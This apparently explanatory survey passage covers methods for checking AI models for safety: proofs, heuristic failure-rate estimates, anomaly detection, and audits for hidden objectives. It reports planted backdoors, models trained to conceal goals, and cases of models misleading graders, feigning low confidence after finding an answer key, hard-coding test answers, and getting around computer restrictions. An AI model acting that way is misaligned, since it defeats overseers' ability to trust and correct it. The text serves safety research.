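Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether compact proofs will work for larger models. They chose the simplest network they could because formal reasoning is demanding and very few large software projects have ever been verified. Their networks lacked MLPs and the usual rescaling steps, and their proofs assume exact arithmetic, although computers round. They also learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks work. The certified circuits can be no larger than the verifier can handle.

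Every task in these studies also has a rule for deciding whether an output is correct. Claim C, about hidden objectives, has no such rule, so better proofs alone would not help with it.

Gross and colleagues think the difficulties come mostly from not understanding the network well enough. If researchers could explain more of it, they could write better proofs about it, so the quality of the proofs measures how much they understand. Structureless noise may be an exception. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up from layer to layer, in which case better interpretability tools wouldn't find one.

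They therefore suggest estimating what the unexplained parts typically do instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, is developing such estimates. Its reason for doubting that proofs will scale is much the same as theirs. A proof has to rule out every harmful coincidence among the unexplained parts, even when no one has reason to expect one.

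## Estimating failure rates from the mechanism instead of proving them

The proof in the example with 32,768 tiny errors had to allow for a total error of 3.3, although the typical total is about 0.018. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes using the typical figure. It would assume that the signs of the errors are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise, and accept that the resulting estimate may need correcting.

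The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but we would expect this if the digits have no pattern, and nobody has found one. ARC calls this kind of argument a *heuristic explanation*. Interpretability researchers often rely on such arguments without saying so. When they find that one curve-detecting neuron activates another, they usually assume that no third neuron cancels the effect.

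ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K network from the work on compact proofs. The explanation approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proven limits did.

### The presumption of independence

The basic rule for making such estimates is the *presumption of independence*. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe it as common in informal mathematics and try to make it precise. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we start from

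P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

Similarly, the starting guess for the average of a product is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]. We revise either guess when someone points out a connection.

The main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

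But the two events are related. If x is odd then so is x + 2, so they are both odd half the time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd only a quarter of the time, so this correction doubles the estimate. Correcting for divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter, because the probability that neither number is a multiple of 3 is ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9 for two unrelated numbers but only ⅓ for x and x + 2. The same reasoning gives a correction for 5, 7 and every larger prime.

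| Connections taken into account | Estimated twin primes below a million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| *True number* | *8,169* |

The last estimate is within 1% of the true number, although nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes. However, the first correction moved the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high, even though the observation about odd numbers is true. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any method to entirely prevent true observations from making an estimate worse.

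An estimate can also be completely wrong. If we look for primes that differ by 1 instead of 2, the first calculation again gives about 6,250 pairs. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The calculation contains no sign of this error. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in such an argument account only for luck, not for the chance that someone has overlooked a connection, whereas a bound from a correct proof has no such gap.

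### A failure at six standard deviations

Suppose researchers find that a model reveals a password whenever an internal quantity z exceeds 60, and that z is the sum of 100 contributions from different parts of the network. Over ordinary prompts, each contribution averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. If the contributions are independent, z has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 and roughly follows a bell curve, so the threshold is six standard deviations above the average. The estimated failure rate is about one in a billion.

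If the threshold were 40, or four standard deviations, the rate would be about 3 in 100,000, which a tester could check by running a few hundred thousand prompts. At six standard deviations, a million prompts would have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. To support the limit by testing alone, a tester would have to run about three billion prompts without a failure. But if z follows a bell curve, measuring it on 10,000 prompts is enough to estimate the rate to within about 30%, because those measurements give the average and the standard deviation.

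Small correlations can make the estimated failure rate far too low. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of z is 100 + 9,900 × 0.01 = 199 instead of 100, and the standard deviation is 14.1. The threshold is then 4.25 standard deviations away, and the failure rate is about one in 95,000, more than 10,000 times the estimate. Researchers who measured z itself would notice the larger standard deviation and could correct the estimate.

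They would probably miss a planted trigger. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a string that adds 100 to z. The model fails on almost all of these prompts, so the true rate is again about 10,000 times the estimate. But the trigger raises the standard deviation only from 10 to 10.005, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of not containing it.

The parts of the network that respond to the trigger are still in the weights, and if someone finds them, correcting the estimate is easy. So the estimate is only as good as the search for structure it is based on, and we need a way to judge whether that search has gone far enough.

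### Surprise accounting

ARC's proposed measure is *surprise accounting*, which counts how much coincidence remains once we have an explanation. It measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about one coin toss is worth 1 bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the facts given the explanation.

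The first term is there because an explanation with enough adjustable details can fit anything. A lower total means a better explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a small circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. Its AND gates output TRUE if both their inputs are true, its OR gates output TRUE if at least one is, and its NOT gates reverse their input. The circuit has two halves that receive the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

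1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE is now less surprising.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern. Describing it costs 15 more bits, and it raises the expected share of TRUE outputs to about 78%.
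4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This costs another 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, it means that the second half always outputs the opposite of the first. One of the two must be true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| Final OR gate | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
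| Also the NOT gates | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The third explanation barely improves on the second, but it makes the fourth possible. The fourth is a proof, though the best explanation of another circuit might not be. If a circuit scrambled its inputs like a good cryptographic hash function, we could probably do no better than treat its output as random.

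The example starts from a fact that anyone can check by running 256 inputs. For a large model, researchers would have to start from something they had measured, such as a failure rate below one in a million. They would look for the explanation that accounts for that fact with the lowest total surprise, then calculate what it implies about rarer failures. ARC suggests that a computer could search for this explanation by adjusting the details of a general-purpose one to reduce the total surprise.

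### No agreed standard for a good argument

A program can check a formal proof, and everyone who accepts the rules has to accept the result. Heuristic arguments have no such rules yet. Christiano and colleagues imagine a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments and giving the same answer if someone repeats an argument. They knew of no estimator with all six.

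Reasonable-looking rules for estimation can fail badly. One such rule is to guess the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose all we can prove about two statements, A and B, is that each is either true or false. The rule then gives each of the four combinations a probability of ½. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination must occur.

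*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we can tell that our guess is probably too low, we should raise it.

The lack of a standard would matter if a developer used such an estimate to argue that a model is safe. Someone who wants a low number can keep looking for connections that reduce it and stop before finding one that raises it. The result can mislead even if every step is valid, as each correction to the twin-prime estimate was. Surprise accounting gives some protection against invented patterns, but not against overlooking real ones.

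### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether information from inside a network helps to estimate rare events. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They estimated how often a given token would get the highest score, using tokens that do so between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs.

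To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² inputs of each kind, or about 4.3 billion. The methods under test had a budget of only 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536, so ordinary sampling would almost never see the token. The four methods were:

- Two forms of importance sampling, which here change the distribution of the inputs instead of the model. One changes the probability of each input token separately. The other changes tokens one at a time in a random walk, so it can find combinations that work together.
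- *Gaussian logit difference*, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, much as in the password example.
- *Quadratic logit decomposition*, which splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

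Both forms of importance sampling did best, followed by the decomposition. The simplest version of the idea, which assumes a bell curve, was barely better than giving the same guess for every token, and its assumption failed even in very small models.

Wu and Hilton still think the other approach is worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Their own decomposition is only a partial step in this direction, because it still relies on sampled activations and would also miss a trigger that none of the samples contained.

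Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods and found problems with the original comparison. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. The true rates for these tokens are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

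Parulekar and Liu added a method that moves artificial activations towards the failure in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Whether it beat the decomposition depended on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton's rule, for a true rate p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Under this rule, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. The decomposition does well because it errs on the high side. Under rules that treat both errors about equally, the new method was usually better. But it also relies on the assumption that parts of the activations are independent, and for some tokens its estimates were far too low, which is the worse error in a safety check.

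All of these results concern a single token, chosen without randomness, on artificial inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. It is much harder to estimate how often a model would produce a harmful plan several pages long.

### Beating sampling on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a clearer target in 2025, when *Competing with sampling* stated a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Running a network on N random inputs estimates its average output with a squared error of about 1/N of the output's variance. The conjecture is that every network has some explanation, no longer than roughly its list of weights, that would let a *mechanistic* method estimate the average at least as accurately with the same computing power.

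Here "mechanistic" means that the method works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If such a method ran a network on 100 inputs and got the output 1 each time, it would record those results but leave its estimate for all other inputs unchanged, unless it had an explanation that covered them too. ARC has no formal definition of the word.

Knowing the mechanism behind a failure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its rate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which occurs once in a million inputs. Their joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million runs in total.

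ARC wants a complete explanation of a network that an algorithm can use, whereas most interpretability research aims for a partial one that people can understand. ARC's explanations might be as long as the network's list of weights and just as unreadable to a person. In verification terms, they would provide very high mechanism coverage without any human understanding.

So far the principle has worked best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without ever running the network.

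For a single neuron the calculation is simple. If a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this from 100 samples would typically give an error of about 0.06. For later layers, the calculation also depends on how the neurons vary together, so the method tracks averages, variances and correlations, and sometimes more complicated relations among three or four neurons. These summary numbers are called *cumulants*, and the method is called *cumulant propagation*.

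The main tests used networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, versions that tracked relations among four neurons began to do worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed depth and for sufficiently accurate estimates, the method's advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

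The method did especially well on rare events. One test estimated the probability that a neuron's total in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, using the same amount of computation as 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually include no such event, so sampling would estimate the probability as zero.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the software. ARC has since started a public contest to improve on the method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds, which are also about random networks.

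### The step to trained networks

Training makes a network useful or dangerous, but it also breaks the method. In a wide random network, complicated relations among many neurons are usually weak, so ignoring them adds little error. Training can make particular relations strong, such as a trigger that activates only when ten tokens appear together. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the problem of trained networks "remarkably hard".

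The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to give the estimator *advice* about which relations matter. The advice would have to come from watching the training, because finished weights may hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite any program so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, says that analysing weights only after training would be hopeless in the worst case. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained.

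If this is right, the developer would have to build the explanation while training the model. ARC thinks this might take about as much compute as the training itself. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model could not build the explanation.

The estimate also needs a distribution of inputs. In the tests this was always a simple formula, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would learn the distribution from samples of real use, on the grounds that the world, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good when tested. This seems fair for ordinary users, but attackers choose their inputs to cause failures.

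Wu and Hilton suggest looking for deceptive alignment by estimating the failure rate over a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet in use. The same idea could be applied to attackers. For claim B, the distribution could be prompts of 1,000 tokens picked at random. Each prompt then has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so a failure rate below that would mean that no prompt of that length reveals the secret. A good enough estimate could therefore cover the whole domain without enumeration, but it would have to be accurate at probabilities far smaller than any experiment has tested. Even a ten-token trigger that works anywhere in the prompt would raise the failure rate to only about 10⁻⁴⁷. A similar share of random prompts would contain a ten-token password by chance, and the model might repeat it, so the specification would have to exclude such cases.

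Claim C would require a mathematical definition of the outcome whose probability we want. For its scheme, ARC assumes a detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic or not, which could be built from other AI models. ARC acknowledges that a more capable model might fool the detector.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC has also proposed a way to avoid covering every input in advance. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* would check each input when it arrives, to see whether the model is producing its answer in the usual way:

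1. Collect inputs on which the developers trust the model's behaviour.
2. Find an explanation of why the model behaves well on them.
3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the output.
4. If it does not, hold the output back or ask a person to look at it.

Suppose a model reviews code and reports "no problems found". On the trusted examples, it gives this answer when the parts of the network that detect programming errors stay inactive. Then someone submits faulty code containing a trigger that overrides those parts, and the model gives the same answer. A person reading the answer would see nothing unusual, but a detector that tracked the mechanism would raise an alarm, even if nobody had seen the trigger before.

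Before release, the developers would then need an explanation for the trusted inputs and a reliable test of whether it applies to a new input, but no guarantee about every input. The detector would raise some false alarms, because a harmless question of a new kind may also use the network in a new way. If it flags one harmless question in 1,000, a service with ten million questions a day will have 10,000 false alarms to deal with.

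It is hard to define "the same explanation". Suppose a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. One explanation of its good behaviour is that it works out whether it is being watched and acts accordingly. That explanation also covers its bad behaviour when nobody is watching, so the detector would not flag it. A narrower explanation, that the model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched, would not cover the bad behaviour, so the detector would flag it. But if the explanation is too narrow, the detector will flag every new input.

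ARC's researcher writes in the *Mike's-Eye View* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Some colleagues are still optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold while ARC concentrates on estimation. Simpler detectors already work in some cases. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to recognise prompts containing a known kind of trigger. Those probes rely on a difference in activations found in the models tested, and a different hidden behaviour might not produce it.

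## Searching a model for problems nobody has specified

Claim C, that the model pursues no hidden objective, is not defined precisely enough to prove, so developers *audit* the model, searching it for a hidden objective or any other behaviour they would not want. Finding a hidden objective refutes the claim, but finding nothing supports it only to the extent that the auditors would probably have noticed a problem if there had been one.

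### How an audit works

Suppose a model puts chocolate in an omelette recipe. Auditors who want to know why could proceed like this:

1. Collect suspicions. Talk to the model about many subjects, read its past conversations and note anything odd, such as the chocolate.
2. Look inside. Use probes for properties the auditors can already name, list the SAE features that are active when the chocolate appears, or have another model describe the activations in words.
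3. State a hypothesis that predicts something new. If the active features concern chocolate, the model may simply have seen too many dessert recipes. If they concern flaws in how developers grade answers, it may be adding whatever it expects to raise its grade.
4. Strengthen or weaken the suspected features, which researchers call *steering*, and see whether the recipes change.
5. Confirm the hypothesis in the model's behaviour, using new prompts on which the competing hypotheses predict different answers.

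It is acceptable for the first two steps to produce many false leads, because the last two will eliminate most of them. But a problem that the first two steps miss will never be examined in the last two.

### A blind auditing game

The chocolate example comes from an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams look for it without knowing what it was, and three teams found it.

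The objective was to please the *reward model*, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, by exploiting its flaws. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were not, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. The other five help an auditor tell whether the model learned to exploit any flaw it has read about or merely picked up 47 separate habits, since a model with only those habits would have no reason to act on the other five.

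SAE features were one way to find the answer. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that earlier successes on this model depended heavily on access to its training data. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues had repeated the game with AI agents instead of human teams. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents. Such a search couldn't find an objective that emerged from training without anyone writing about it.

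### Describing activations in words

An SAE gives auditors a list of features that someone still has to interpret. An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained to do this step too, by turning activations into ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a kind that answers questions. The auditor records an activation v in the model under study and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the question:

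h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same magnitude as the existing activation h. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the activation.

They then tried the oracles on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, oracles matched or beat the best methods that used only prompts.

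Oracles also make things up, and it can be hard to tell whether a right answer came from the activations. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as anyone reading the text could. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that an oracle could not reliably tell when a model had changed its answer to suit the user without mentioning the user. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this failure came from how the oracle's answers were scored. The oracle tended to answer "No" to everything, so its accuracy on a similar task was 50%, but its probability of answering "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was right. Scored on that probability, the oracle got 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

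Their improved oracles still often invent details, but asking the same question several times helps. On the secret-word task, about 47% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but they had to discard four fifths of the cases. That is acceptable for an auditor following up leads, but not for one who wants to report that there is nothing to find, because the problem could be among the discarded cases.

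An oracle also needs a question, and in a search for unspecified problems nobody knows what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a *natural language autoencoder*, which describes an activation without being asked anything in particular. It consists of two language models. The first turns an activation h into a description z, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

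‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The descriptions captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Like an SAE, the method leaves an unexplained remainder.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and many of their details are false. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only statements about the text, because nobody has an independent record of what a model "suspects" or "plans".

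They gave the autoencoder to AI agents auditing the model from the blind game. The agents could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, while an SAE trained on general text did not help. This is the best evidence so far that descriptions of activations can replace a search of the data, but the auditors had advantages that they would lack with an unknown problem. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located features for the flaws of reward models. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued.

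The autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the documents about the Oxford study. That seems to have helped here, but shared training can also cause blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles fine-tuned on a hidden word failed to report that word in other models' activations. An ordinary oracle could recover the word, but the failing oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers. An auditor who makes an oracle from a suspect model may therefore copy the model's tendency to conceal information along with its knowledge.

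### Comparing the tools on 56 models

Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations and with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models.

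An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one other tool:

| Additional tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many variants | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, in many variants | 53.2% |
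| The auditor writes the start of the model's reply, in many variants | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automatic behaviour tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three tools examines the model's internals. In each, another language model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

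Activation oracles were among the best tools that look inside the model, but they beat ordinary chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours. Tools of this type raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. The hardest models had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on them was 22%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

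Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The agent was shown an SAE feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but then asked general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. A more capable agent might do better with the same tools, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. For now, the benchmark results give a developer with limited time good reason to work on varied prompts before interpretability tools.

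This conclusion differs from the one the blind game suggested, and the two tests have different criteria for success. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder helped agents find the common cause of the odd behaviours but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. In AuditBench, agents only have to find the behaviour. The cause matters more for claim C, because an objective may lead to behaviour that no one has seen yet.

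### Why planted problems may be easier to find

Nearly all the evidence about auditing tools comes from problems that researchers planted, including the sleeper agents on which MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes scored near-perfectly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) extends probes to models that sabotage their work or deny having a hidden goal. After a denial, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", then read the activations at the point where the model would be lying. They report that probes can catch deception that appears nowhere in the model's text.

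Researchers usually plant a problem by briefly training a finished model on examples of a single behaviour. This may leave an unusually clear mark, because much of the resulting change in the activations relates to that behaviour, even on unrelated text. A problem that emerged gradually during ordinary training would be mixed with everything else the model learned.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this concern by using seven training methods to plant the same behaviours in models. The behaviours included a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in any discussion of the military. They adjusted the methods so that the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often. One method mixed the examples into the original training data late in training instead of adding them afterwards, which is closer to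 how a natural problem might arise.

Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and three other tools detected the behaviour much more easily under some training methods than others. Models trained with the more realistic method were often harder to read, and models that learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers were harder still. No training method was consistently easiest across behaviours and tools, so auditors can't correct a score on planted problems by subtracting a fixed amount. The models had only about a billion weights, and larger ones may differ, but the results give good reason to doubt a tool that has succeeded on only one kind of planted problem.

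Researchers have also begun to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used conversations in which an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B, flattered users, claimed to have run code it hadn't, or proposed to cheat on programming tasks. Each method had to separate these from conversations without the fault. Activation oracles scored 0.796 on average, slightly better than asking the model itself (0.776) but worse than having another model read the transcript (0.828).

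The best method was an *observer*, a separate role that the researchers trained the same model to play. The observer answers questions about the model's behaviour, and the training rewards answers that match what the model does. It scored 0.907, which means that, given one faulty conversation and one sound one, it rates the faulty one as more suspicious about 91% of the time. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing the model's weights gives the observer information it couldn't get from the text. But someone had to ask about each fault by name, and one of the tests had only 40 conversations. The observer would be useful for checking a suspected fault, but these results don't show that it can find faults nobody has suspected.

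*Would this change your answer?* (2026) searches for natural problems that nobody has named, starting from real user conversations. An automated system samples a model's replies, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompt to see which changes make the behaviour disappear. The system has produced thousands of proposed explanations. The researchers don't treat them as correct, but they can measure how well each one predicts the effect of further edits. No one can tell from the results how many problems the system missed, because there is no complete list of a natural model's problems.

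### What Anthropic found before releasing its models

Anthropic used these tools on several models in 2026, before releasing them or deciding whether to. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user was really a Russian speaker, well before the model had written any Russian. This prompted the auditors to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Some details in the descriptions were invented, but that didn't matter because the auditors confirmed the explanation from the training data.

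In another test of Opus 4.6, the auditors rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this conclusion. An auditor who had only searched the descriptions for the word "deception" might have reported a plan to deceive.

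Claude Mythos Preview produced more worrying cases. When told not to use macros in a program, it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. According to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model's text contained no such reasoning. In a case from Anthropic's system card, the model came across an answer key. According to the verbaliser's description, too much confidence would look suspicious. The model did give the right answer with low confidence.

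The system card also shows that a feature's label can be misleading. When Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions on the computer it was using, features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, although their labels might suggest it would make the model safer. The features had apparently been restraining it.

The auditors also looked for signs that the models recognised tests. For Opus 4.6, they took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of transcripts from real programming work, and more than 5% of transcripts from 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. Steering the model towards or away from recognising a test changed the share of flagged transcripts in the expected direction,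 so the measure has some validity.

The measure also misses cases. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model itself wrote that it might be in one. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens long, but even descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare situations, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test.

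Anthropic tried to suppress Mythos Preview's recognition that it was being tested. According to the system card, this modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These findings are reassuring only if the suppression worked, and it is unclear from the results how much of the recognition was removed. If only half was, the model could behave worse than the card reports when it doesn't recognise tests at all.

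In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described activity inside a language model that they compare to a *global workspace*, a term from psychology for the small part of mental activity that a person can report. For each word, their *Jacobian lens* finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many prompts, most increases the model's tendency to output that word later. When the model is asked for the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, the direction for "France" becomes active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers replace it with the direction for "China", the model gives China's currency instead.

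An auditor could use the lens to list concepts that a model is using but has not written down. But the lens finds only concepts that make the model more likely to produce particular words, and the model may also process a concept in ways that don't have this effect. An auditor who finds nothing with the lens therefore learns little about processing outside the workspace. Szablewski and colleagues included the lens among their four tools, and its success also depended on how the behaviour had been planted.

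### How much a clean audit is worth

Auditors can estimate how much they miss by planting known problems, having colleagues who don't know about them run the audit, and counting how many they find. Let π be the probability of a real problem before the audit, and d the share of planted problems the audit finds. If real problems are as easy to find as planted ones and the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after a clean result is

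π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

Take 1,000 models, of which 100 have a problem, and an audit that finds 80% of problems. It flags 80 models and passes the other 920, including 20 with a problem. A clean result therefore reduces the probability from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%. The other rates in this table come from AuditBench:

| Share of problems found | Probability of a problem after a clean result |
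|---|---|
| 22% (average on the hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 35.5% (chat only) | 6.7% |
| 58% (best tool) | 4.5% |
| 80% | 2.2% |

The AuditBench figures overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it had ten guesses and every model had something to find. In a real audit, someone would have to investigate all ten guesses for each model, including models with no problem. False alarms also make a positive result much weaker evidence. Suppose 100 models have a problem and 900 are sound. If an audit that catches 80% of the bad models also flags one sound model in five, it flags 80 bad models and 180 sound ones, so only 31% of flagged models have a problem. Among the models it doesn't flag, 2.7% have a problem, compared with 2.2% if there were no false alarms.

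The starting probability matters just as much, and nobody knows it for hidden objectives. A clean result from the 80% audit would lower a starting probability of 50% only to 17%.

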